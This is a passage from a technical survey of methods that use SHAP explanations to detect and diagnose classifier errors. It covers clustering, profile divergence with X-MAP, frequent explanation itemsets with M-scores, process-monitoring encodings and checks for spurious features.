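One would expect such an overlap if a few features dominate the model. Average absolute SHAP values also leave out what value a feature had and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Since Gold and Silver customers under 60 get the same explanations, a table of averages would give customer type the same importance in the true positives and in the Silver errors.

Zamanzadeh and colleagues also used a tool that fits a decision tree to the model's errors. The tree identified conditions, laboratory tests and medications that differed from the top SHAP features. The features behind most predictions therefore need not be the ones that separate right predictions from wrong ones.

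In a third analysis, they compared the feature values of patients with the same true label. False negatives differed significantly from true positives in 10 features, and false positives differed from true negatives in 36. Some of the largest differences were in features that also drove the model's predictions, and the researchers called these features potential confounders. But the model had made opposite predictions for the two groups in each comparison, so they would be expected to differ in the features it relies on.

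The same difficulty affects Ucuzal and Kıvrak's (2025) study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer*, which used blood tests and other routine data from 309 patients to distinguish malignant from benign tumours. Their best model was right 89% of the time. They examined 27 false negatives (their confusion matrix implies 25), which were cancers the model had classified as benign. The two main biomarkers, the proteins HE4 and CA125, had median absolute SHAP values about 40% lower in these patients than in those whose cancer the model detected.

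This compares false negatives with true positives. Since the model relies on HE4 and CA125 to recognise cancer, it will mostly miss patients in whom these markers push less strongly towards "malignant". The 40% figure describes how the model misses cancers, but is not evidence that it uses a misleading feature. Comparing the false negatives with the true negatives would show whether anything distinguishes the missed cancers from correctly classified benign tumours.

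The individual explanations are more informative. Ucuzal and Kıvrak found two patterns:

- In about 70% of the missed cancers, HE4 and CA125 were raised, but not enough to produce a strong push. Other features, such as a low age, pushed towards "benign".
- In about 30%, both markers were unexpectedly low and no other feature stood out.

An average over all 27 patients would hide the difference between these two groups. The percentages are rough because they correspond to about 19 and 8 patients. The role of another protein, AFP, in the first pattern is also uncertain. The researchers list high AFP among the features that pushed towards "benign", and their summary of the model's average behaviour agrees. But in the one patient whose explanation they print in full, a low AFP level pushed strongly towards "benign", lowering the model's score by 2.51, while HE4 raised it by 2.05.

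SHAP values might also be generally larger or smaller for errors than for correct predictions. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, tested this on two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles. For each classifier, Ghosh explained 100 true positives, 100 true negatives and all the false positives, and averaged the absolute SHAP values of the words. The false positives had larger values than the true positives in one classifier, which had 37 false positives, and smaller values in the other, which had 12. With so few false positives, the contrast may be partly chance. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the size of SHAP values alone identifies errors.

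With text, a developer can also compare how often words appear in each type of error. Salehi, Raissi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets*, trained a random forest to recognise tweets by depressed people. On 616 test tweets, it produced 58 false negatives and 67 false positives. The researchers took the ten words and phrases with the largest SHAP values and counted how often each appeared in the two groups. The word for lethargy appeared in 19.4% of the false positives (13 tweets) and 5.2% of the false negatives (3 tweets). A word for lacking energy appeared in 9.0% of the false positives and in none of the false negatives.

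Salehi and colleagues conclude that the model misses depressed people who do not use the typical vocabulary. This is plausible, but false positives and false negatives differ in both their prediction and their true label, and words that lead the model to predict depression will be more common among its positive predictions. Figures for the correct predictions are missing, though the test set had about 74 true positives and 417 true negatives. If "lethargy" also appears in 19% of the true positives, it does not help distinguish them from false positives, but if it appears in only 5%, the model probably gives it too much weight.

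Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined how SHAP attributions are distributed over the words of a comment. Their toxic-comment classifier made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives on 4,000 test comments. In the examples they chose, a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term, often dominated the false positives, while the false negatives had weak and scattered attributions. But they did not count how often these patterns occurred, and they describe the true positives inconsistently, first as depending on a few words and elsewhere as depending on many. To find out whether false positives depend more on a single word than true positives do, one could compare the top word's share of the total absolute SHAP value in the two groups.

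### Clustering the explanations

Averages are a poor summary when a quadrant contains several kinds of error. Clustering algorithms group cases with similar numbers, and a developer can apply them to SHAP values instead of the original features. Two cases then fall into the same cluster if their features contributed to the classifier's output in similar ways.

Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, simulated 1,500 cases with ten features and three classes. Two features mostly determined the class. Cases usually belonged to one class if both features were positive, another if both were negative, and the third if their signs differed. The original data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values of an XGBoost model formed four. Two of these corresponded to the two ways of reaching the third class, with either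 the first or the second feature being the positive one.

They computed each case's SHAP values with a model that had not trained on it, repeated this with different splits of the data, and averaged the results. This makes the clusters less likely to reflect noise the model has memorised. The number of clusters is still partly a matter of judgement, because one of the four could also count as two that differed mainly in a feature of little importance. Lin and Fukuyama also warn, in their later comparison of models, that UMAP, which they use to plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions, can create clusters that are not in the data.

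Their work does not deal with errors. To apply it to errors, a developer would cluster the positive predictions and check whether some clusters contain an unusually large share of false positives.

Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues tested essentially this in *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications* (2022). They wanted to reduce the false alarms that human analysts have to check. On each of four data sets, they trained a gradient-boosting classifier and clustered its positive predictions, once using the original features and once using the SHAP values. They then measured how well each set of clusters distinguished true from false positives.

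Their main measure was homogeneity, which in its standard form is

1 − H(outcome | cluster) / H(outcome)

Here the outcome is whether a positive prediction is true or false, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Homogeneity is 0 if knowing a prediction's cluster does not help to guess its outcome, and 1 if every cluster contains only true positives or only false positives.

| Data set | Prediction task | Homogeneity, original features | Homogeneity, SHAP values |
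|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | 0.012 | 0.154 |
| Heloc | Risk on a home-equity loan | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| German Credit | Credit risk | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| Bank fraud | Fraudulent transaction | 0.196 | 0.172 |

SHAP values gave better results on the first two data sets but not on the other two. On German Credit, however, adjusted mutual information, a related measure that corrects for chance, rose from −0.010 to 0.030. On bank fraud, it fell from 0.047 to −0.017, which is no better than random grouping. All these figures are low. Even on Adult, knowing the cluster removes only about 15% of the uncertainty about whether an alarm is false.

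Arslan and colleagues also searched for rules that pick out groups with many false positives. They scored each rule by its lift, the share of false positives among the matching cases divided by their share among all the positive predictions. For the 20 best rules, the average lift was:

| Data set | Rules on original features | Rules on SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Heloc | 1.18 | 1.37 |
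| German Credit | 5.20 | 24.13 |
| Bank fraud | 50.50 | 48.22 |

A rule that matches only false positives has a lift of 1 divided by their share of all alarms. The highest lifts in the study therefore suggest that false positives made up about 20% of the alarms for Adult and 23% for Heloc, but only about 2% for German Credit and bank fraud. This may be why clustering gave no gain on the last two, since an algorithm that looks for a few large groups can easily mix so few false positives in with other cases. A rule search targets the false positives directly and works better. However, German Credit has only 1,000 applicants, so it had at most about 24 false positives, and a rule that matches one or two of them can reach a very high lift by chance.

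In a follow-up paper, *Towards Refined Classifications Driven by SHAP Explanations* (2022), Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues gave the SHAP values to a second classifier, a small neural network. It re-examined either the positive predictions, to remove false positives, or the negative ones, to recover false negatives. On positive predictions, this two-step system had the highest F1 on seven of nine data sets, but its largest gain over the original classifier was only from 60.0 to 61.9, on a bank's marketing data. The improvement over the original classifier was not statistically significant for positive predictions, but it was for negative ones.

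The comparison also somewhat favours the two-step system. Each reported F1 is the best found after trying nine cut-offs per classifier, so the two-step system's score is the best of 81 combinations, while the original's is the best of nine.

SHAP values add no information about a case beyond its features and the model's behaviour. They can make a pattern easier to find, as in the simulation with two routes to one class, but they can also hide one. For example, Gold and Silver customers under 60 have identical SHAP values, so they fall into the same cluster. That cluster contains 250 true positives and 80 false positives, a false positive share of 24%, compared with 26% among all positive predictions. A second classifier that received only SHAP values could not separate the Gold customers from the Silver ones either.

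How the developer encodes the feature can change this. If customer type is split into four yes-or-no columns instead of a single column, most of the credit goes to the Silver column for Silver customers and to the Gold column for Gold customers. The two groups then have different SHAP values and can form separate clusters. Giving the second classifier the original features too would also solve the problem.

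### Distance from a profile

A third approach builds a typical explanation for each kind of prediction and measures how far a new case departs from it. *Visually Analyze SHAP Plots to Diagnose Misclassifications in ML-based Intrusion Detection* (Mia, Islam and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which an analyst makes the comparison by eye. XGBoost classifiers label network traffic as an attack or as benign. The average SHAP values of the 20 most important features are stored separately for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. When the classifier predicts an attack, the analyst sees the new case's SHAP values drawn over the averages for true positives and for false positives, and judges which they resemble more. For benign predictions, the analyst uses the averages for true and false negatives. If the plots are unclear, the analyst trusts any prediction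 with a probability of at least 0.90.

A graduate student played the analyst for 100 cases from each of three data sets, without knowing the correct labels. The student caught 56 of the 90 errors and wrongly overruled only 3 of the 210 correct predictions. The researchers do not compare this with the simpler rule of doubting every prediction whose probability is below 0.90, but they report the figures needed to do so:

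| Data set | False positives the student caught | False positives below 0.90 | False negatives the student caught | False negatives below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 91% | 5 of 15 (33%) | 42% |
| NF-UQ-NIDS-v2 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 80% | 9 of 15 (60%) | 79% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 70% | 12 of 12 (100%) | 83% |

On the first two data sets, using the probability alone would have caught more errors while casting doubt on 0.2% to 6% of the correct predictions. On HIKARI-2021, it would also have cast doubt on 52% of the true positives, so the plots may have helped there. The percentages for the student come from small samples, and the student sometimes used the probability too.

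Errors made up 30% of the student's cases, far more than in real use. On CIC-IoT-2023, the classifier was right 99.7% of the time. In 100,000 predictions, half of them for attacks, it would make about 315 errors. At the student's success rates, the analyst would correct about 140 of these but wrongly overrule about 1,400 correct predictions. The 1,400 figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single wrongly overruled case, but when errors are rare, overruling even a small share of correct predictions can add more errors than the analyst removes.

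Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, replaced the visual judgement with a calculation. Their system, X-MAP, looks for errors in spam and phishing detection, where "positive" means spam or phishing. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier. Each message has 10,017 features, mostly words and short phrases, along with a few measures such as its length.
2. Compute the SHAP values and split them by sign. For a value φ, the positive part is max(φ, 0) and the negative part is max(−φ, 0). Values of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 thus become (0.5, 0, 0.1), the support for "spam", and (0, 0.2, 0), the support for "legitimate". Keep the 200 highest-ranking features for each class. The ranking favours features that contribute a lot when they are active, with some allowance for how often that happens.
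3. Group the features into ten topics for each class. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table of messages and features, X, by a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers, X ≈ WH. W links messages to topics, and H links topics to features. Each feature goes to the topic where it has the largest weight. Adding up a message's SHAP values within each topic gives its topic scores. The average scores of the true positives, rescaled to sum to 1, form the true-positive profile, and the true negatives supply another.
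4. Measure the distance. Compare a message that the classifier called spam with the true-positive profile, and one that it called legitimate with the true-negative profile. A large distance suggests an error.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a message with topic shares p and a profile with shares q, let m be the average of the two. Then

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ)

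where k runs over the topics and a term with a share of zero counts as zero. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if they have no topic in common.

As an example with only three topics, suppose that the true positives owe 60% of their support for "spam" to words about prizes, 30% to words about money and 10% to contact details:

| | Prizes | Money | Contact details | Divergence from profile |
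|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive profile | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Message A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Message B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The classifier labeled both messages as spam, but for message B the reasons were unusual. Message B might be a real message from a company that gives its phone number.

With logistic regression on a collection of text messages, Zhang and colleagues found an average divergence of 0.549 for false positives and 0.205 for true positives. The averages for negative predictions were closer, at 0.121 for false negatives and 0.054 for true negatives. The gap was about 2.4 within-group standard deviations for positive predictions and 1.3 for negative ones, so false negatives overlap with correct predictions much more than false positives do.

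Zhang and colleagues then used the divergence to detect errors, and compared it with standard detectors that use only the classifier's predicted probability. They used AUROC to measure how well each detector ranked errors above correct predictions. The best of eight versions of X-MAP reached 0.98 for positive predictions by logistic regression, and beat the standard detectors. For negative predictions, X-MAP's best result was 0.88, while the standard detectors reached 0.94. They suggest that many false negatives lack strong, coherent signs of spam that X-MAP could detect.

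The results are less favourable for two other common types of text classifier. The standard detectors did better even on positive predictions, scoring 0.97 against 0.96 with a support vector machine and 0.98 against 0.95 with naive Bayes.

The researchers also combined X-MAP with a standard detector. The detector first rejected enough predictions to catch 95% of the errors, along with many correct predictions. X-MAP then restored the rejected predictions that matched the profile. This worked well with logistic regression, where the basic version restored 903 correct predictions (94% of those wrongly rejected) and only 78 errors (15%). With naive Bayes, it restored 95% of the correct predictions but also 76% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues calculate net benefit as the number of restored correct predictions minus the number of restored errors, which treats a missed phishing email as no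 worse than a false alarm.

### Detecting an error and finding its cause

Most of these methods try to detect which predictions are probably wrong. That can be enough for a bank or a security team, which can send doubtful cases to a person and leave the classifier unchanged. But a developer who wants to change the training data needs to know why the predictions are wrong. A probability of 0.52 is a good reason to doubt a prediction, but it doesn't show which feature to examine.

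A distance from a profile can give such a hint, because the divergence is a sum over topics. For message B, the missing words about prizes account for 0.30 of the 0.60, the excess of contact details for 0.27, and money for the rest. If many false positives have the same excess of contact details, the developer might suspect that the classifier relies too much on telephone numbers. Zhang and colleagues mention selecting better training data as a possible use, but they did not retrain a classifier or test whether the topics help analysts.

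A correct prediction can also have an unusual explanation. For example, a new kind of spam may differ greatly from the profile even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

Conversely, a wrong prediction can have an explanation typical of correct ones, a particular risk with spurious features. A detector that flags low-confidence predictions would miss a Silver customer under 60, whose predicted probability is 0.90. X-MAP would also miss this customer, because their SHAP values are the same as those of the Gold customers among the true positives.

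The two groups differ in the value of customer type, and the labels show that the Silver predictions are wrong. The developer therefore has to keep the feature values alongside the SHAP scores and count how often each feature-value pair, or combination of pairs, occurs among the false positives and among the true positives. Rizzi and colleagues do this by mining frequent explanation itemsets.

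## Finding the feature patterns that mark the errors

Rizzi and colleagues look for feature-value pairs, and combinations of them, that mark the errors. They shorten each explanation and collect the combinations that recur within a quadrant of the confusion matrix. They then score how well each combination separates errors from correct predictions.

### Shortening the explanations

Rizzi and colleagues compute SHAP scores for the class that the classifier predicted, so a positive score always supports the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. They keep only the pairs with the most impact from each explanation, using a threshold t that the user sets and that was 10 in their experiments. This is almost certainly a number of pairs per case, because the scores lie between −1 and 1, so a minimum score of 10 would exclude every pair.

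Selecting a fixed number of pairs can include some that contribute almost nothing. In the Silver experiment, only customer type and age determine the training label, so once a classifier has learned the rule, two pairs receive nearly all the attribution. The other eight selected pairs have scores close to zero. A developer could exclude them by also requiring a minimum absolute score, such as 0.02.

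Numerical features also need to be grouped into ranges. "Age = 45" and "age = 46" are different feature-value pairs, so neither will recur often, even if the classifier treats everyone under 60 alike. The examples below assume the developer has grouped ages into "under 60" and "60 or over".

### Frequent itemsets

Rizzi and colleagues then sort the shortened explanations by quadrant and mine each quadrant for frequent explanation itemsets, which are sets of feature-value pairs that often appear together. The technique comes from retail, where analysts use it to find products that customers often buy together. Here each explanation corresponds to a shopping basket and each feature-value pair to a product.

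The support of a set is the share of baskets that contain all of it. Suppose that a quadrant has five false positives and that the developer keeps three pairs for each:

| Case | Top pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Silver, under 60, basic check |
| 2 | Silver, under 60, complex check |
| 3 | Silver, under 60, basic check |
| 4 | Silver, basic check, no earlier claims |
| 5 | Gold, under 60, complex check |

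Silver appears in four of the five cases, so its support is 0.8. The set {Silver, under 60} appears in three, which gives 0.6. If the developer requires a support of at least 0.6, the frequent itemsets are {Silver}, {under 60}, {basic check}, {Silver, under 60} and {Silver, basic check}.

Checking every possible set would take too long with real data, since even ten pairs form 1,023 sets. Mining algorithms avoid most of this work because adding a pair to a set can never raise its support. The best-known algorithm, Apriori, counts single pairs first, then builds each larger size of set only from the frequent sets one size smaller. In the example, {under 60, basic check} has a support of only 0.4, so Apriori can rule out {Silver, under 60, basic check} without counting it.

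A case must have all of an itemset's pairs to match it, but it needs to match only one of the itemsets listed for a quadrant. A quadrant can therefore contain several unrelated kinds of error, each with its own itemset.

This step works poorly on small quadrants. With eight false negatives and a minimum support of 0.25, a set counts as frequent if it appears in just two cases. If two of the eight happen to share all ten of their top pairs, the algorithm returns at least 1,023 itemsets, most of them meaningless.

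### The M-score

Support describes one quadrant at a time. To compare groups of cases, Rizzi and colleagues rank the itemsets by the M-score. For an itemset i and two opposite classes of cases, C and D, it is

M(i) = |C ∩ Tᵢ| / |C| − |D ∩ Tᵢ| / |D|

where Tᵢ is the set of cases that match i and the vertical bars denote the number of cases in a set. The first fraction is the share of class C that matches the pattern, and the second is the share of class D that does. A score of 1 means that every case in C matches and no case in D does. A score of 0 means that the pattern is equally common in both, and a negative score that it is more typical of D. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, under the name Youden's index, to judge how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones.

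Rizzi and colleagues compute it for two different comparisons:

- Positive against negative predictions, over all the cases. A high score marks a pattern that goes with a positive prediction, whether right or wrong.
- Wrong against correct predictions, among cases with the same prediction. A high score marks a pattern that goes with the errors.

They make both comparisons for negative predictions as well, with the classes exchanged.

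Suppose a feedback set contains 500 insurance claims and, unlike in the earlier data, a few Silver customers do have positive claims. The classifier predicts "positive" for 160 claims and "negative" for the other 340. Of the 160 positive predictions, 100 are correct and 60 are wrong.

| Pattern | Wrong positives (60) | Correct positives (100) | Negative predictions (340) | M-score, positive against negative | M-score, wrong against correct |
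|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 54 | 5 | 51 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Silver and under 60 | 52 | 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Complex check | 24 | 30 | 119 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Under 60 | 57 | 96 | 119 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Gold and under 60 | 4 | 91 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.84 |
| Gold | 4 | 93 | 51 | 0.46 | −0.86 |

For Silver, the wrong-against-correct score is 54/60 − 5/100 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. "Under 60" scores 0.61 in the other comparison, so age matters a great deal to the classifier, but "Under 60" scores only −0.01 in this one.

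The procedure uses SHAP only to choose candidates, then computes the M-score from the feature values that cases have. A Silver customer therefore counts as a match for {Silver} even if customer type was not among the top ten pairs for that prediction. This lets the procedure separate Gold from Silver customers whose SHAP values are identical, but it can also admit features that the classifier does not use. For example, a card code that duplicates the customer type could take one of the eight filler places in many explanations even if the classifier does not use it. The code would then get the same M-score as Silver, 0.85.

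Because the M-score depends on shares of whole classes, it favours patterns that cover many errors over patterns that are reliable signs of error. For example, a small group of claims from one office might account for 6 of the 60 wrong positives and none of the correct ones. Its score would be 0.10, the same as for a complex check. Yet every positive prediction in that group would be wrong, compared with 24 of the 54 (44%) with a complex check, which is little more than the 38% among all positive predictions. Checking the share of matching cases that are wrong, as well as the M-score, can help a developer find small, distinct sources of error.

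The formula also doesn't account for the number of cases. Suppose half of all correct negative predictions involve a basic check, and the type of check is unrelated to the errors. Among eight false negatives, six or more will still have a basic check about 14% of the time, which gives a score of at least 0.25. With dozens of candidate patterns, a few will probably reach that level by chance.

### Combining the patterns

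The rankings produce six lists. One contains the patterns most typical of positive predictions, and another contains those most typical of negative predictions. The other four contain the patterns most typical of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, each compared with the other cases that received the same prediction. The developer chooses a number k, and the procedure keeps the top k patterns from each list.

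To describe the false positives, Rizzi and colleagues combine every pattern from the positive-prediction list with every pattern from the false-positive list, which gives k² combinations. If i₁ is a pattern from the positive-prediction list and i₂ one from the false-positive list, the result is the pair

(i₁ ∪ i₂, i₂)

The first element is a condition that selects training cases, and the second is the set of values to change in them. With k = 1, the insurance example gives i₁ = {under 60} and i₂ = {Silver}. The procedure therefore selects Silver customers under 60 and marks only the customer type for change.

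The method does not randomise age, because age contributes to both correct and wrong positive predictions, and randomising it would weaken a rule that the classifier got right. Age still belongs in the condition, because silver customers aged 60 or over correctly receive a negative prediction and their records don't need to be altered.

For true positives, the pairs have the form (i₁ ∪ i₂, ∅), where the empty set means that nothing should change. Here i₂ is {Gold}, with a correct-against-wrong score of 0.86. The resulting condition, Gold and under 60, protects the matching training cases from later changes. The procedure handles true negatives and false negatives the same way, but starts from the list for negative predictions. This produces k² pairs for each of the four quadrants.

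This separation between the condition and the values to change works less well for larger k. With k = 2, the false-positive list also includes {Silver, under 60}, which scores 0.82. The second element of the pair is now that whole pattern, so the procedure marks age for change along with customer type. Age is not specific to the errors and entered the list because it appears with Silver. A developer could prevent this by dropping any longer pattern that does not score higher than every shorter pattern it contains.

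Other combinations are harmless. For example, the second pattern typical of positive predictions is {Gold, under 60}. Combining it with {Silver} gives a condition that no customer can meet, so it selects no cases.

### When the classifier relies on a single feature

The M-score can miss a spurious feature if the classifier relies on it completely. This follows from Rizzi and colleagues' formula, although they do not present the case.

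Take the classifier for cows and camels, and suppose that it predicts "camel" exactly when the background is desert. It labels 100 pictures as camels, of which 80 show camels and 20 show cows standing on sand. Counting "camel" as the positive class, the background is desert in all 20 false positives and in all 80 true positives:

M(desert) = 20/20 − 80/80 = 0

The same happens with any numbers. If the classifier predicts "positive" exactly when a feature is present, every true positive and every false positive has the feature, so both shares are 1. No negative prediction has it, so the feature gets the highest possible score, 1 − 0 = 1, in the comparison of positive with negative predictions.

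"Desert" is therefore at the top of the positive-prediction list and becomes part of the condition, but it is not among the values to change. To be changed, it would also have to be among the top k error patterns, and with a score of 0 it is included only if fewer than k other patterns score higher. Even then it may not be changed, because its correct-against-wrong score is also 0. If the true-positive list has room for it as well, the procedure will treat "desert" as a pattern typical of correct predictions and protect every training picture with a desert background, leaving none to change.

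The features that fill the list instead may be worse. The false positives are all cows and the true positives are all camels, so any feature that distinguishes the two animals, such as horns, gets a high wrong-against-correct score. The classifier ignores horns, so their SHAP value is zero. But if the developer keeps ten pairs per case and the classifier uses only one feature, horns could still take one of the remaining places. The procedure would then randomise a feature that a better classifier should learn to use.

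The Silver experiment avoids the problem because the classifier can use either Gold or Silver to make a positive prediction, and only Silver is spurious. Most correct predictions rely on Gold, so Silver stands out among the errors. This contrast shrinks as more correct predictions also depend on the spurious feature. For example, if 70 of the 80 camels stood in the desert and the classifier recognised the other 10 by their humps, the score for "desert" would be 1 − 0.875 = 0.125.

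Comparing the false positives with the true negatives would reveal the desert, but also every legitimate feature that the classifier uses. A more practical safeguard is to read the list of patterns typical of positive predictions. A pattern with a score near 1 almost determines the prediction by itself, and someone who knows the subject can judge whether it should.

### How the encoding limits the search

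The procedure can only find patterns made of the features that the classifier receives. In process monitoring, the choice of features is not obvious, because cases are event sequences that vary in length, while most classifiers need a table with fixed columns. Rizzi and colleagues compare three encodings, which are ways of turning the sequences into such a table.

| Encoding | What the columns record | Example of a pattern |
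|---|---|---|
| Simple-index | The activity at each position | Second event = Create Questionnaire |
| Complex-index | The activity at each position and the data attached to it | Customer type = Silver |
| DECLARE | Whether a rule about the order of activities holds, and how often it applied | Every Reject Claim is eventually followed by Send Questionnaire |

The simple-index encoding has no column for customer type, so the Silver error cannot appear as a pattern in its explanations. Someone who saw only those explanations might instead attribute the error to an activity that happens to be more common among Silver customers.

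Patterns that can occur anywhere in a sequence are hard to find with either index encoding. Rizzi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned from noisy data to predict "positive" whenever staff reject a claim and later send the questionnaire. Both encodings split this pattern into a separate one for each pair of positions, such as rejection at position 2 and questionnaire at position 3, or rejection at position 2 and questionnaire at position 4. A sequence of seven events has 21 such pairs. If 54 of 60 false positives contained the pattern and were spread evenly over these pairs, each pair would cover two or three cases and have a support of about 0.04. The miner would probably discard all 21, although together they would account for 90% of the false positives.

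DECLARE is a language that describes a process by rules instead of a fixed order of steps. One of its rules, response(a, b), requires that whenever activity a happens, b happens at some later point. The encoding gives each rule a column with one of these values:

- −1 if the case violates the rule
- 0 if the rule never applied, because a did not happen
- n if a happened n times and b followed every time

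Consider a case with the events a, b, c, a, b, c, d, a, b. Activity a happens three times and b follows each time, so response(a, b) has the value 3. No c follows the last a, so response(a, c) has the value −1. For an activity e that never happens, response(e, b) has the value 0. (Rizzi and colleagues use response(d, b) as their example of a 0, but d does happen in this sequence and b follows it, so by their definition the value should be 1.)

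With this encoding, all 54 false positives share the feature response(Reject Claim, Send Questionnaire), wherever the two events occur. They form a single itemset if staff rejected each claim once. If staff rejected a claim twice and sent a questionnaire afterwards, the feature has the value 2, which makes a different feature-value pair.

There are very many possible rules, so Rizzi and colleagues select some from the training set. They find activities that often occur in the same cases and build every possible rule from these activities, including both response(a, b) and response(b, a). They keep the rules that hold in a large enough share of the cases and drop any rule that a stronger one implies. A rule that holds in too few training cases never becomes a feature, so the procedure cannot find an error that depends on it.

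A rule can also count as violated only because the process is still running. If staff have rejected a claim but not yet sent the questionnaire, the rule has the value −1, although they may send it the next day. A pattern that contains a violated rule may therefore mean only that the prediction was made early.

The DECLARE columns, as Rizzi and colleagues define them, contain no customer data, so this encoding cannot represent the Silver error. Conversely, *Uncovering Patterns for Local Explanations in Outcome-based Predictive Process Monitoring* criticises most existing explanation techniques for using only data attributes, such as the loan amount, which means they cannot identify a sequence such as calling the customer before validating the application. Vazifehdoostirani, Buliga and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-oriented local explanation using context-aware process patterns*, combine several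 perspectives on a process in one explanation. They report improvements of between 2–3% and 15–20%, depending on the event log, but they aim to explain predictions rather than repair the classifier.

A developer could also put the complex-index and DECLARE columns in one table. This would make both errors visible and allow mixed patterns, such as a Silver customer whose rejection led to a questionnaire. But more columns would then be candidates for the ten places in each explanation. Columns that describe the same events in different ways are also strongly correlated, which can split the SHAP credit between them.

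### From manual to automatic selection

In the original procedure, which Rizzi and two colleagues published in 2020, a person selected the patterns. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (Musabayli, 2020), a master's thesis they supervised, describes how this worked in software. Musabayli added the procedure to Nirdizati Research, a web application for training and testing predictive models on event logs.

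The explanations came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one case. The application mined frequent itemsets from them and listed the k most frequent patterns for each quadrant in a table. One row, for example, covered seven true positives in which the second event was a low insurance check and the third a low medical history check. The user ticked the patterns to randomise, and the application then trained a new model and displayed its scores beside the old model's.

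In Musabayli's test, a decision tree received the first five events of each insurance claim, labelled by whether staff accepted the claim. With k set to 6, the user chose one pattern from the false negatives, in which the second event was the creation of a questionnaire. The table gave limited help in finding this pattern because it ranked patterns by frequency within one quadrant. In the example with 60 wrong positives, it would have put "under 60" ahead of Silver, and the user would have had to compare the quadrants by eye.

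The 2023 version replaces this judgement with the two M-scores and the rule for combining patterns. It also uses SHAP and adds the DECLARE encoding. A later journal version, *Explain, adapt, retrain* (2026), describes the pipeline as completely automated, unlike the semi-automated earlier work. The developer still has to choose the encoding, the number of pairs to keep per case, the minimum support and k, and each of these choices can determine whether a pattern is selected.

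Automation makes the selection repeatable and saves someone from reading long tables, but a person can use knowledge that is not in the data. The M-score is a difference between two shares, so it cannot show which of two features, such as a desert background and a pair of horns, is irrelevant to whether an animal is a camel. A biologist would immediately see that it is the background. The person in the 2020 version could also select a pattern that was equally common in correct and wrong predictions, which is necessary for the classifier that relies on a single feature. A sensible compromise would be to use the M-score to produce a short list and have someone who knows the process approve each pattern before anyone changes the data.

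### More than two classes

Rizzi and colleagues test the procedure only on two classes, but they state that it generalises to more. The M-score needs little adjustment, because the developer can compare one class with all the others combined. Suppose an insurer's classifier predicts whether a claim will end in payment, rejection or a court case. To study the "payment" predictions, the developer would first find the patterns that are more common among them than among all other predictions, and then compare the wrong "payment" predictions with the correct ones.

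The wrong predictions of "payment" now include two kinds of error, because the claim may really have ended in rejection or in court. Suppose there are 30 of each, all the rejected claims come from Silver customers, and none of the court cases or correct predictions do. Silver's score against the correct predictions is 30/60 − 0 = 0.50. If the developer scores the two kinds of error separately, Silver scores 1 for the rejected claims and 0 for the court cases, which shows that the pattern occurs only in the rejected claims.

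With many classes, there may be too few errors of each kind to score separately. A classifier with c classes can make c(c − 1) kinds of error, which is 6 for three classes and 90 for ten. If a ten-class classifier misclassified about 10% of the 768 claims in the insurance feedback set, it would make about 77 errors, an average of less than one of each kind. A developer with many classes would have to score the most frequent confusions separately and group the rest.

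## Telling a spurious feature from other causes of error

A pattern typical of the errors can come from a spurious feature, but it can also come from wrong labels, missing information, a group with few training cases, overlapping classes, or the cut-off between positive and negative predictions. Randomising a feature in the training data weakens a false link if the feature is spurious, but may destroy information that the classifier needs if something else caused the errors.

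### Four checks

For a spurious feature to be the cause, the classifier has to use the feature, and the feature's link to the label has to fail in the cases where the classifier will work. SHAP values are evidence only about the use, and imperfect evidence at that. A developer can test both points more directly:

- Change the feature. Replace the suspect value, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction moves. If it stays put, the classifier probably doesn't use the feature, although it may use a correlated one.
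- Compare the link in two data sets. Count how many of the cases that match the pattern are positive, first in the training data and then in the feedback data. For Silver customers under 60, the share falls from 100% to zero.
- Collect fresh data. Feedback data from the same source as the training data may contain the same false links, so labelled cases from another office, year or hospital make a stronger test.
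- Ask an expert. Someone who knows the subject can judge whether the feature could have a stable connection to the label.

Comparing the two data sets can mislead, because the developer picked the pattern for being common among the feedback errors. Suppose that a claim matching a pattern has an 80% chance of being positive in either data set, and that the feedback set contains ten such claims. There is about a 3% chance that five or fewer of the ten will be positive, so among 100 such patterns about three will look suspicious by chance. The developer can avoid this by searching for patterns in one half of the feedback set and counting the positive claims that match them in the other half.

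*UNMASK* combines several of these checks for text classifiers. Its main test uses pairs of sentences, which the classifier labels according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word "never" appears. The method finds features linked to a label in one part of the training data and keeps those whose link recurs in another part. It then examines pairs that contain the feature but have a different label. If the classifier still predicts the linked label more often than it does without the feature, a language model rewrites the sentences to remove the feature while preserving how they relate. The method then measures how far the prediction shifts.

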